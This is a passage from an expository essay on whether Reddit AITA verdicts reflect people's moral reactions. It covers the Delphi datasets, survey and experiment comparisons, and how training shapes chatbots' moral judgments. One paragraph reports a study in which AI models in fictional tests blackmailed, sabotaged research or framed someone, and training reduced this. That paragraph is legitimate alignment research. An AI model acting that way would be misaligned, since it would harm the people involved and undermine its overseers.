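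A worker who saw only the title of Tom's post, and not his story or anyone's verdict, might write "It's bad to gossip about your friends" and "You should keep your promises". Both rules are sensible, but a reader couldn't tell from them whether Tom was at fault. The collection has 292,000 such rules. Workers also rated features of the rules, including how many people would probably agree with them. That rating is a guess about other people, which a worker can make accurately without sharing the norm or feeling anything about the case.

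Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers rate each of 400 rules, including 100 based on AITA titles, so researchers can study disagreement about those rules. The public dataset doesn't describe the workers, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to request the workers' gender, age and income from the dataset's creators.

The third dataset, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines material from these two and three others. In *Can machines learn morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) used its 1.7 million examples to train Delphi, a system that judges short descriptions of conduct. About 87 percent of the examples come from Social Chemistry. The researchers expanded its 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million examples, many of them made automatically by turning statements into questions, adding context or reversing a rule's judgment. The Norm Bank therefore contains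 far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments.

| Dataset | What came from forum users | What came from paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| *Scruples*, Anecdotes | Stories and verdicts | Nothing |
| *Scruples*, Dilemmas | Descriptions of acts | Choices of the less ethical act |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Post titles used as prompts, for over half of the situations | Rules, judgments and ratings |
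| Commonsense Norm Bank | Many of the situations | The judgments, many of which software then reworded |

The Norm Bank uses Dilemmas but not Anecdotes, so it contains no verdicts from AITA commenters. Delphi's answers are therefore poor evidence of what AITA users think, even though many of the situations it learned from came from AITA posts.

### What 92.8 percent measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judges 92.8 percent of unseen examples correctly. In their detailed results, this figure is for the validation set, which researchers use to make decisions during training. The figure for the separate test set is 93.0 percent. Both appear to be averages of two scores from human evaluations, in which a majority vote of three workers decided whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible.

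The researchers also checked how often Delphi's answers to descriptions of conduct matched the stored labels. With three classes (good, bad and up to the individual), they matched for 79.6 percent of the test examples. Merging "good" with "up to the individual" raised the score to 92.7 percent, although Delphi's answers were the same. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore depends on how the classes are grouped, a choice like the one that changed the label for Tom's thread. Both scores measure agreement with paid workers on short descriptions, so they don't show how well Delphi would predict forum verdicts on full stories.

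### When a prediction becomes a prescription

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released Delphi as a public demo in October 2021. AI2 (2021) described it in a newsletter as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes". Users soon got it to produce racist and sexist judgments. AI2 added a disclaimer within days and then made visitors accept terms and conditions, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reports that the researchers also added filters to correct the output.

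Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a system can't remain purely descriptive. A dataset of judgments can at best describe what a particular population thought at a particular time. But when a user enters a situation and Delphi answers "It's wrong", it ranks one way of acting below another, which is a moral prescription whatever its developers intended.

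They add that disagreement is useful in a description but becomes a contradiction in a guide to conduct. Averaging the judgments doesn't solve this. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average can be very accurate because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, and a majority may be prejudiced, as many Europeans are against Roma people. Talat and colleagues think societies correct such views through debate. A system that simply gives an answer leaves out that debate, and nobody can hold it responsible for the answer.

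Their objection is strongest against the form of Delphi's answers. A system that answered "about 70 percent of these American workers would call this wrong" would be making a prediction, much as a historian can say what Victorians would have condemned without condemning it too. People could still treat the percentage as advice, but unlike with Delphi's "It's wrong," they would know whose opinion they were following.

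Storing the distribution of verdicts would help with this, but it wouldn't settle what to do. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, ask how a machine should act given that 70 percent of annotators consider an action right and 30 percent consider it wrong. Someone would still need a moral argument for following the majority.

### Whose morality Delphi learned

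Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi adapted versions of standard questionnaires about morality. Its answers gave more weight to personal autonomy than to community or religion, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. They supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important but opposed harming some people for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to reflect the values of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who probably made most of the judgments it was trained on.

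The evidence for this match is indirect. The researchers had incomplete information about the annotators, so they relied partly on studies of Mechanical Turk workers in general. Because Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of a questionnaire, they also had to score how consistently it rejected opposing statements. Some of its answers don't fit the profile. It labelled putting ketchup on a Caesar salad as wrong, along with all five harmless but disgusting acts in one set, such as a family eating their dead dog. People whose morality centres on autonomy and harm usually don't condemn such acts.

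Fraser and colleagues suggest that diverse views disappeared when researchers averaged several annotations into one label. That can't be the main explanation for the Social Chemistry material. It has 365,000 sets of ratings for 292,000 rules, so about three quarters of the rules or more had only one set, with nothing to average before training. But minority views can also disappear during training, because a model that has to give one answer will tend to give the one most common in similar examples.

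A single answer can hide disagreement. An early version of Delphi responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later version responded "It's acceptable". Neither answer reflects how divided Americans are on abortion. In a 2021 Pew poll, 59 percent said it should be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent said it should be illegal in all or most.

### The reply from Delphi's developers

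In the 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say they only want to describe people's moral judgments. They compare Delphi to a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a theorist collects many people's judgments about particular cases and looks for the principles behind them. They acknowledge that drawing conclusions about what people should do from patterns in these judgments would require further argument.

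The comparison with Rawls is only partly convincing. He counted only judgments by people he considered competent, made when they were calm and knew the relevant facts. Many of the workers behind the Norm Bank had only a sentence to judge from. A sentimentalist who follows Hume or Adam Smith would also object, because these workers had little chance to correct their first reactions.

The later journal version makes narrower claims. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of American participants, and acknowledge that the participants were mainly educated, white workers. They say that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on everyday moral decisions. They cite Talat and colleagues for the view that moral disagreement makes it hopeless to give machines human values. They answer that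 research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between people's moral systems. This is a reasonable reply about disagreement, but it doesn't address the objection that people can agree and be wrong.

Following Rawls's later work, Jiang and colleagues propose combining people's judgments with principles that can overrule them. They tested whether Delphi affirmed the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 groups of people. It failed to do so in 1.3 percent of cases, most often for poor people and others of low social status. They then paid workers to correct Delphi's answers to a selection of questions that users had asked the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. A model trained with these corrections failed in 0.7 percent of cases.

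Workers supplied the corrections, but the researchers chose which questions needed them and counted any denial of a right as an error, however common that opinion was. There are good moral reasons for doing this, but the corrected model partly reflects what its developers think people should say, which makes it less useful as evidence of how people actually judge.

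## Testing the text against reactions gathered in other ways

More comments from a forum can't show whether other people react as its commenters do. To find that out, researchers need reactions gathered in another way, ideally to the same conduct. Psychologists have asked survey participants to judge AITA posts and similar stories, recorded people's moral emotions during the day, measured bodily responses, and watched what people do when somebody could get hurt. These methods also have faults, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the forum comments are misleading.

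### AITA and a sample of the American public

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) compared AITA with stories from a sample of American adults. They used 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from April 2018 to July 2021. After reading several hundred posts, they drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma, such as breaking a promise, telling a hurtful truth and failing to do what a relative expects. Paid participants sorted 5,090 posts by type, and the researchers trained a language model on the results to classify the rest.

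Commenters were harshest about cheating, where 45 percent of the verdicts, weighted by upvotes, blamed the poster. Lying came second (43 percent) and being judgmental third, ahead of deliberate harm. Commenters were most lenient toward people who hadn't done what someone close to them expected (24 percent).

The researchers then asked 550 Americans, recruited to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. They discarded 40 responses that were too short or written by ChatGPT. Another 144 people read the remaining 510 stories, sorted them into the 29 types and rated how much each writer was in the wrong.

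Types of conflict that were common on AITA tended to be common in the survey too, with a correlation of 0.73. Yudkin and colleagues had predicted at least 0.4 before collecting the data. This is fairly good evidence that the forum's conflicts resemble those that worry other Americans, but a type's frequency could differ widely between the forum and the survey. Privacy violations appeared in 2.3 percent of AITA posts and more than 10 percent of the survey stories. Part of that gap may arise because software classified most of the posts, while people classified the stories.

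Types that AITA commenters judged harshly also tended to get high ratings for wrongness in the survey, with a correlation of 0.68. Yudkin and colleagues conclude that AITA's negative ratings "reflect real-life wrongness judgments", which is more than the result can support. The analysis was exploratory, so they hadn't committed to a prediction, and it has only 29 data points, one for each type. A correlation of 0.68 means that one set of ratings accounts for about 46 percent of the variance in the other. If the 29 types are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.42 to 0.84.

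Averages for whole types can also hide disagreements about individual posts. Forum users and survey raters could disagree about many broken promises, and their averages could still be similar if the disagreements cancelled out.

The stories in the comparison differed as well as the judges, so either could explain a difference between the two sets of ratings. A broken promise on AITA might mean missing a sister's wedding, while one in the survey might mean forgetting to return a call. The people recruited to match the census only wrote the survey stories, and the 144 raters judged them. Yudkin and colleagues don't describe those raters as representative, so the 0.68 can't show that AITA's verdicts match those of the American public.

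A less prominent result is more useful because it concerns the same posts. The 1,227 participants who sorted the 5,090 AITA posts also gave their own verdicts on them, and these had a correlation of 0.59 with the forum's. Only 3.4 people judged each post on average, and such small groups lower the correlation by chance alone. Suppose that *n* people judge each post and that the true rates of condemnation are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Even if the forum's rates were exactly right, the correlation would reach only about:

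*√(n / (n + 2))*

With 3.4 judges, the figure is 0.79. Dividing 0.59 by 0.79 gives an underlying correlation of about 0.74, though this estimate depends on how much the participants' opinions really varied from post to post.

The correlation would probably also be lower in a random sample of posts. Commenters clear most AITA posters, but the researchers chose equal numbers of posts where commenters had condemned the poster, cleared the poster or been divided. Having many clear-cut cases on both sides makes agreement look better.

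These comparisons suggest that people give similar answers when asked who is "the asshole" and who is "in the wrong", and so that AITA's verdicts don't just reflect the forum's own conventions. But none of the comparisons measured feelings, and both study participants and AITA commenters can calmly judge someone's conduct to be wrong.

### Private judgments of the same posts

Chen and colleagues asked people to judge AITA posts, then tested whether the forum's opinion would change their minds. Each of the 2,159 participants read two posts from a set of 135, so about 32 people judged each post. Participants first decided in private whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. One group then saw what percentage of AITA verdicts agreed with them, a second saw how certain the commenters on each side seemed, and a third saw both. A control group chose a topic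 label for the post instead. Everyone then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened in 5.3 percent of cases in the control group and 15.9 percent in the group that saw how the forum had split. Participants changed their verdict in 3.2 percent of cases in the control group and 8.9 percent in the other. People who learned they were in the forum's minority weakened their judgments in 27.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.9 percent for those in the majority. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. When they weren't already fully confident, participants who saw it became more confident in 25.9 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group.

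The participants saw only percentages, not new facts or arguments. AITA commenters can usually see both the reasons and the numbers, so either may influence their verdicts. The experiment may also understate the effect of the numbers, because people who have just given a verdict may want to appear consistent, whereas a commenter who reads the thread before forming an opinion has no earlier answer to defend.

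Participants gave their first verdicts before seeing anyone else's opinion, so these verdicts are a separate test of the forum. According to figures in the appendix, the first verdict opposed AITA's majority in 439 of 1,072 cases (41 percent) in the group that was about to see the split, and in 476 of 1,084 cases (44 percent) in the group that was about to see both kinds of information.

These rates are high partly because Chen and colleagues chose divisive posts. In 105 of the 135, between 30 and 50 percent of commenters had disagreed with the majority. The minority averaged 34 percent across the whole set, so about 34 percent of first verdicts would have opposed the majority if participants had answered as commenters did, and 50 percent if they had tossed coins. The actual figure for the two groups combined was 42 percent, about halfway between. For these hard cases, the forum's verdicts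 were only a rough guide to what people thought in private. Most AITA threads are less divided, so the result doesn't show how often people disagree with the forum in general.

The gap between the forum's 34 percent and the participants' 42 percent may exist because the participants differed from the commenters. The participants were 39 years old on average, half were men, and 24 percent lived in South Africa. But commenters may also have influenced one another. Seeing the split raised the rate of changed verdicts by about 6 percentage points over the control group. If all of those extra changes had been toward the majority, opposition among people who saw the split would have fallen from 41 to about 35 percent, close to the forum's figure. This assumption is generous, because some people probably moved away from the majority, but social influence could still explain much of the gap.

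### Feelings recorded during the day

Both studies asked people about strangers' problems. With experience sampling, researchers can instead ask people about things they have just encountered themselves. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues used this method to study moral events among 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. They contacted participants by phone five times a day for three days, asking each time whether the person had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour. Participants who said yes described the event and rated their emotions.

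Prompting people through their phones to report moral reactions avoids some of AITA's selection effects, because they also report reactions too mild to make anyone write a post. They describe kind acts as well as bad ones. They often know the people involved, whereas an AITA commenter has only the poster's account.

The psychologist Molly Crockett used these data in a 2017 article about moral outrage online. She reported that people were more likely to learn about immoral acts online than in person or through traditional media, and that the acts they learned about online provoked more outrage. The internet might make people angrier, but people also encounter different acts online and in person. For example, someone may read about a massacre on a phone and meet a rude cashier in a shop. To separate the effect of the medium from the seriousness of the act, researchers would have to present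 the same act in both settings.

Experience sampling captures only events that people recognize as moral. Carson was furious with his parents about his sister's car, but he might have reported it as a disappointment instead of a wrong. Repeated questions could also make participants more alert to right and wrong than usual.

*Pragmatic Neuroethics* describes a study that prompted people only once a day and asked about the past 24 hours. This was less of a burden than more frequent prompts, and participants could describe a whole episode. But someone who was furious at breakfast may remember only mild annoyance by evening. People may also be reluctant to report their own bad behaviour, so such a diary is probably better evidence of anger at others than of guilt.

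To compare these reports with online writing, researchers need both from the same people. They could ask participants for permission to collect their posts, then check which of the events that angered participants appear in them. Hofmann's data can't show which events people wrote about online, though they do show which moral events people notice when nobody has asked them to write a story.

### What the body can reveal

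Bodily measures such as sweating, heart rate and small movements of the facial muscles don't depend on what people are willing to say, but they are hard to interpret. Sweaty palms show that someone is aroused, but the cause could be anger, fear or excitement. Even if it is anger, sweating doesn't show whom the person is angry with.

Bodily reactions can also occur when nobody has done anything wrong. In an experiment published in 2012 by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, people performed pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they performed harmless actions or watched someone else perform the violent ones. They knew that nobody would be hurt, so the constriction did not reflect disapproval of a real wrong.

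Conversely, a calm but sincere verdict, of the kind Adam Smith explained by conditional sympathy, may involve no bodily change. Bodily measures are therefore most useful for checking what people report. If participants who say a post made them furious show no more arousal than those who say it did not affect them, researchers should doubt those answers.

### Choices with real consequences

What people do when something is at stake might seem to reveal their real morality. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and told them that another person was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could pay up to £1 to weaken or prevent each shock, and at the end a random draw could multiply any money they had left by as much as ten. They watched the other person's hand react on what they believed was live video, though the researchers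 had recorded it earlier.

All 20 participants kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. Only 7 percent said they would keep anything, and the average was £1.53. When the researchers described the task to 88 other people, 74 percent predicted the opposite, that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

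The groups were small, and they differed in more than whether the shocks seemed real. One group made 20 decisions with money in front of them, while the other read a paragraph and imagined the whole session. In a second study, people's imagined choices came closer to the real ones as the researchers gave them more detail, so the short description may explain part of the difference between imagined and real choices in the first study.

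This is a good reason to distrust a commenter who writes "I would never cancel on a friend", but a weaker reason to doubt that the commenter disapproves of Nina. Someone who kept £12 may have felt guilty about it, and guilt is a moral reaction. The experiment also had participants rate their own distress after each shock, and for a sentimentalist those ratings are more informative than the amount of money.

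Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, found that answers to hypothetical dilemmas could be related to people's feelings without predicting what they did. Students rated ten such dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button to send it to a single mouse instead, though no mouse was actually shocked.

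The students' earlier answers didn't predict whether they pressed the button. But the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* reports that, among those who pressed it, students who had favoured sacrificing one to save several acted faster and felt less doubt and discomfort. Another 83 students only imagined the mice, and 66 percent of them said they would shock the single mouse, according to ScienceAlert. The other third said they wouldn't, about twice the rate of refusal among students who faced real mice.

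Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, questioned how much this showed about ordinary moral dilemmas, because the researchers had replaced human victims with mice and death with electric shocks. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied that their sample was large enough to detect a meaningful relationship. Earlier answers did predict the choice among the students who only imagined the mice, and the researchers calculated that the real experiment had at least a 97 percent chance of detecting an equally strong relationship.

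That contrast is also a reason for caution about the AITA comparisons, because one set of answers about imagined situations can predict another set but predict little about conduct. The agreement between forum verdicts and survey verdicts may partly be of this kind.

Later experiments make hypothetical answers look more useful. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. Their answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), people's choices affected other participants' payments, and their hypothetical answers from four or five years earlier still predicted those choices to a statistically significant degree.

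Real choices are also an imperfect standard. When participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the same decision again, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. An observer who saw only one choice could easily have misunderstood their principles. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes psychologists' habit of applying the label "utilitarian" to decisions to act, as though the choice revealed the reason for it.

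Most of this research concerns what people would do themselves, while AITA commenters judge what someone else did. But *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* reports that people's moral judgments also differed between hypothetical scenarios and the same scenarios acted out in real life. AITA falls between the two, because the events are supposed to be real, but commenters read about them as a written story about strangers, and their verdict has no consequences for them.

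### Correcting the forum's figures

If researchers know how a forum's commenters differ from the people they want to study, they can try to correct for the difference. Besides giving each author one vote, they must decide whether to count upvotes. Yudkin and colleagues calculated condemnation rates for AITA posts with and without upvotes and found a correlation of 0.96, so the choice barely affects which posts look worst. Counting upvotes can still reverse the result in a close thread such as Tom's.

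Reweighting corrects for demographic differences. The researcher calculates the condemnation rate *r* in each group, multiplies it by that group's share *w* of the target population, and adds up the results:

*adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …*

Suppose that 81 percent of the commenters on Nina's story are women, and that 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men condemn her. Overall, 56 percent condemn her. Adjusted to a population with equal numbers of women and men, the rate is 50 percent.

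Reweighting works only if the people who comment judge like others in the same demographic group. If angry men are more likely to comment than calm men, giving men more weight also gives angry men more weight. Reweighting also can't represent people who are absent from the sample. Few AITA commenters are over 60, and counting the verdicts of three retired people 50 times would mostly amplify their individual quirks. Researchers also need to know the commenters' demographics, and most AITA users never state their age or gender.

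When a correction would depend on guesswork, it is more honest to report bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the evidence. Suppose again that 1,000 people read Nina's story and 160 comment, 90 of them to condemn her. Then 56 percent of the comments condemn her, but nobody knows what the other 840 readers thought. The share of all readers who condemn her could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of those 840 do, to 93 percent, if they all do.

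A researcher can narrow this range with assumptions or with more data. If condemners are between one and three times as likely to comment as other readers, the earlier formula for silent readers gives a range of 30 to 56 percent. The table shows how the range changes with other starting points.

| What the researcher assumes or finds out | Share of readers who condemn Nina |
|---|---|
| Nothing about silent readers | 9% to 93% |
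| Condemners are one to three times as likely to comment | 30% to 56% |
| The same, but up to 10 percent of comments misstate the writer's reaction | 22% to 66% |
| In a random sample of 200 silent readers, 50 condemn her | 25% to 35% |

The first three rows give the limits that follow from each assumption, and the last gives a 95 percent confidence interval. The limits in the second row would be wrong if people who disapproved of Nina tended to keep quiet.

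Answers from 200 randomly chosen silent readers would narrow the range far more than thousands of extra comments could. In the last row, if 25 percent of the 840 silent readers condemn Nina, that is 210 people, and adding the 90 commenters who condemn her gives 300 of the 1,000 readers. A random sample of silent readers is hard to get because outside researchers can't see who has opened a thread. The next best approach is to recruit people who read AITA, show them new posts and record which ones they would normally have commented on.

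### A test protocol

The following test would check whether AITA verdicts can stand for the moral reactions of a particular group, such as American adults.

1. Write down whose reactions the text is supposed to represent, which reactions count, and how much people should know before they react.
2. Choose 200 posts at random from a full archive, without favouring popular or divisive ones.
3. Recruit two panels, one representative of the target group and one of regular AITA readers, including those who never comment. Have 50 people from each panel judge each post without seeing any replies.
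4. Ask how angry the post made them, with whom, and whether the anger is justified. Ask also for a verdict, and vary whether the verdict or the questions about anger come first.
5. Contact the participants again a few days later, tell half of them what the commenters' reasons were, and repeat the questions.
6. Before looking at the answers, calculate a condemnation rate for each post from the forum, with one vote per author, and state its bounds.

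If each person judged five posts, each panel would need 2,000 people, slightly fewer than Chen and colleagues recruited. Having fifty judges per post would also remove most of the noise that affected Yudkin and colleagues' comparison. Under the same assumption about how opinions are spread, the highest possible correlation would rise from 0.79 to 0.98.

The researcher should decide in advance what would count as failure. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a study with more at stake might need stricter ones.

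| Claim about the text | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| It shows how many people condemn an act | The forum's rates differ from the representative panel's by more than 10 percentage points on average |
| It shows which acts people condemn most | The forum exaggerates condemnation of some acts much more than others, enough to change their order |
| It shows what people feel | The forum's verdicts match the panel's verdicts but not its reported anger |
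| It shows considered reactions | The forum's verdicts match the panel's first answers but not those it gives after hearing the reasons |
| It is worth using instead of a small survey | Five panel members predict the rest of the panel's verdicts better than the whole thread does |

Text that fails the test in one row may still be suitable for the other uses. For example, text that matched people's verdicts but not their anger would be of little use to someone who follows Prinz, but it could still show which norms people accept.

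Comparing the two panels would help to identify the source of any distortion. If AITA's verdicts match those of its regular readers but not those of the public, its readership is unusual, and reweighting may help. If the verdicts don't match even those of regular readers, the distortion comes from who chooses to comment or from what people write when they have an audience, and adjusting for age and gender is unlikely to remove it.

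## Judging what a language model learns from the text

Even if AITA's verdicts passed every part of that test, a language model trained on them might not reproduce them. Developers choose which text to use, and later training changes how the model answers. A chatbot's verdict on Nina is therefore less direct evidence of people's reactions than the comments are.

### How forum text reaches a model

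Developers can get forum posts for pretraining from web crawlers, which follow links and copy pages, or by licensing them. Google and OpenAI signed agreements with Reddit in 2024. A crawler saves a thread as it stood on one day, perhaps before most comments arrived, while a licensed feed can include scores and the order of replies. The developers of leading models publish little about their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of AITA a model was trained on.

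Developers also filter what they collect. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, so the votes selected the linked pages and not the comments. Google's C4, a collection of web text from the same year, left out every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. "Asshole" is on that list, so such a filter would remove nearly all of AITA but keep politer advice forums.

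A system can also look up forum text when someone asks a question, which is called retrieval. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, which finds relevant comments and combines them into one reply. They turned posts from 20 advice and support forums, including r/relationship_advice and r/Marriage but not AITA, into 10,000 questions and submitted each one three times.

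The tool was much more likely to use comments that voters had already scored highly. The median comment it used was at the 91st percentile for score within its thread, compared with the 45th for comments it didn't use. It was also more likely to use early comments. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 percent of all comments but only 0.5 percent of those the tool used, so unpopular opinions rarely reached the reader.

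Formal comments were more likely to appear in the replies, and comments about personal experience were less likely to, even after Goyal and colleagues adjusted for score and position. The tool also rewrote the comments it selected. Words such as "I" and "me" fell from 3.3 percent of the words in the quoted comments to 0.06 percent in the replies, and toxicity scores fell by 87 percent. Some comments may have appeared because they answered the question better. The researchers couldn't measure this directly, but their main results held when they tested for it.

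If Nina asked such a tool about her broken promise, it would probably leave out a late comment like "I cried when my friend did this to me". That comment is better evidence of a felt reaction than a tidy paragraph about keeping promises.

General chatbots seem to retrieve Reddit text much less often. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, only 18 of the 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit. If other chatbots are similar, most of what they have learned from forums comes from training.

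### What next-word prediction learns

Pretraining penalizes a model whenever it gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. Suppose a share *p* of the comments in some context begin with YTA and the rest with NTA, and the model gives YTA a probability of *q*. Its average penalty is:

*−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)*

The average penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the best possible predictor matches how often people write each verdict. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 readers condemned Nina, but 56 percent of the comments did. A perfect model would give YTA a probability of 56 percent. A bigger model or more training on the same text would bring the prediction closer to 56 percent, not 30 percent, because readers who wrote nothing don't affect the penalty. Each comment counts separately, so an account that posts 100 comments affects the penalty 100 times.

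A model can learn how many people hold a view if its training text gives the number. One trained on news about the 2021 Pew poll can repeat that 59 percent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. But nobody has polled Americans about most of the conflicts on AITA.

The prediction also depends on what kind of text the model appears to be continuing. Suppose 80 percent of AITA comments condemn a broken promise, compared with 40 percent of replies on gentler advice sites. If *w* is the weight that the model in effect gives to AITA as the likely setting, then:

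*probability of condemnation = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w)*

A story titled "AITA for cancelling on a friend?" might make *w* 0.9, which gives 76 percent. The same story in neutral language might make it 0.3, which gives 52 percent. Nobody's opinion has changed, and neither figure is the share of people in any group who condemn Nina. Researchers who want a model to estimate AITA's verdicts should therefore make clear that they are asking about AITA.

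### What later training changes

A pretrained model continues text, and developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to score the preferred replies higher. Developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing too far from its pretrained behaviour. An AI system can also rate the replies, often against written principles.

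Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a gentle reply to Nina over a harsh one. In the standard version of the method, the difference in score between the two replies, *d*, is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is:

*odds of a gentle reply after training = odds before × e^(d/β)*

With a *β* of 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a gentle reply by about 30. A model that replied gently 44 percent of the time before training does so 96 percent of the time afterward. If the forum had been much harsher and the pretrained model had replied gently only 20 percent of the time, the figure after training would be 88 percent. The pretraining text still affects the answer, but much less than the raters do. Training also turns a 70 percent majority among raters into a nearly uniform reply.

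Written principles can replace popular opinion more directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic created examples of its model Claude advising users about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The process did not use forum verdicts to determine which advice was good.

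The researchers tested the results in fictional situations where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. After training on this advice, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1 percent of cases. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19 percent. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI simply declining to misbehave had reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 percent, so the explanations in the advice seem to have mattered.

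Kutasov and colleagues think that models fall back on what they learned in pretraining when later training hasn't prepared them for a situation. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

These experiments tested how an AI behaves, not how it judges people. If the same pattern applies to moral verdicts, habits learned from forums should be most visible in cases that are rare in chatbot training. That training often includes users asking about quarrels with friends, so forum habits may have less influence there.

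*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, also states a standard other than forum opinion. It reorganizes the company's description of how its models should behave under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. OpenAI wants models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. It also says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

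Common opinion still has a role in this standard. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Online threads about wedding invitations and shared bills contain many of those norms, and a model can learn from them what people expect without treating the majority's verdict as correct. Michael Smith drew a similar distinction between recognizing a norm and embracing it.

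Later training also makes chatbots less useful to researchers who want to know what the original text contained. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study that found assistant training makes models worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation of models. A pretrained model without this training would be a better guide to the text, but developers seldom release their most capable models in that form.

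### How models judge AITA posts

Models trained on much the same web text can give different verdicts on the same posts, which suggests that forum text does not determine their verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) collected 3,272 AITA posts from early 2025 and gave three models the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. GPT-4.1 answered NTA for 79 percent of the posts in one run and 85 percent in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for about 55 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for about 51 percent.

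Any two of the models gave the same verdict on only 53 to 66 percent of posts before they had access to each other's answers. Their reasons also differed, with GPT-4.1 appealing more often to personal autonomy and honest communication and the other two putting more emphasis on empathetic dialogue. Differences in training data could explain some of this, but later training probably matters too. A researcher who used only one of these models could easily mistake its developer's choices for the forum's opinion.

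The same two researchers tested how easily verdicts change in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B 2,939 AITA posts, both as written and with changes not meant to affect the moral conflict. Small edits, such as altering the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. This is no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since they gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 percent of unchanged posts.

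Rewriting the posts from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. The rate was 27 percent when the story moved into the third person, and still 21 percent when it stayed in the first person but lost its AITA language. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the same central conflict. The changed verdicts fit the idea that models respond partly to the kind of text a post appears to be, although the study didn't test whether pretraining was the cause.

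How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered just as much. Asking for the explanation first changed about 23 percent of verdicts. When the models received only the story, without a request to judge it, they blamed the narrator in 9 percent of cases instead of 38 percent. The 38 percent isn't typical of AITA posts, because the researchers chose a sample balanced across verdicts. They used another model to sort the free-form replies, and human annotators agreed on the category for only 66 percent of the replies they checked, so the 9 percent is approximate. Still, a chatbot would probably respond more kindly if Nina told it about her weekend than if a researcher asked it for a verdict on her.

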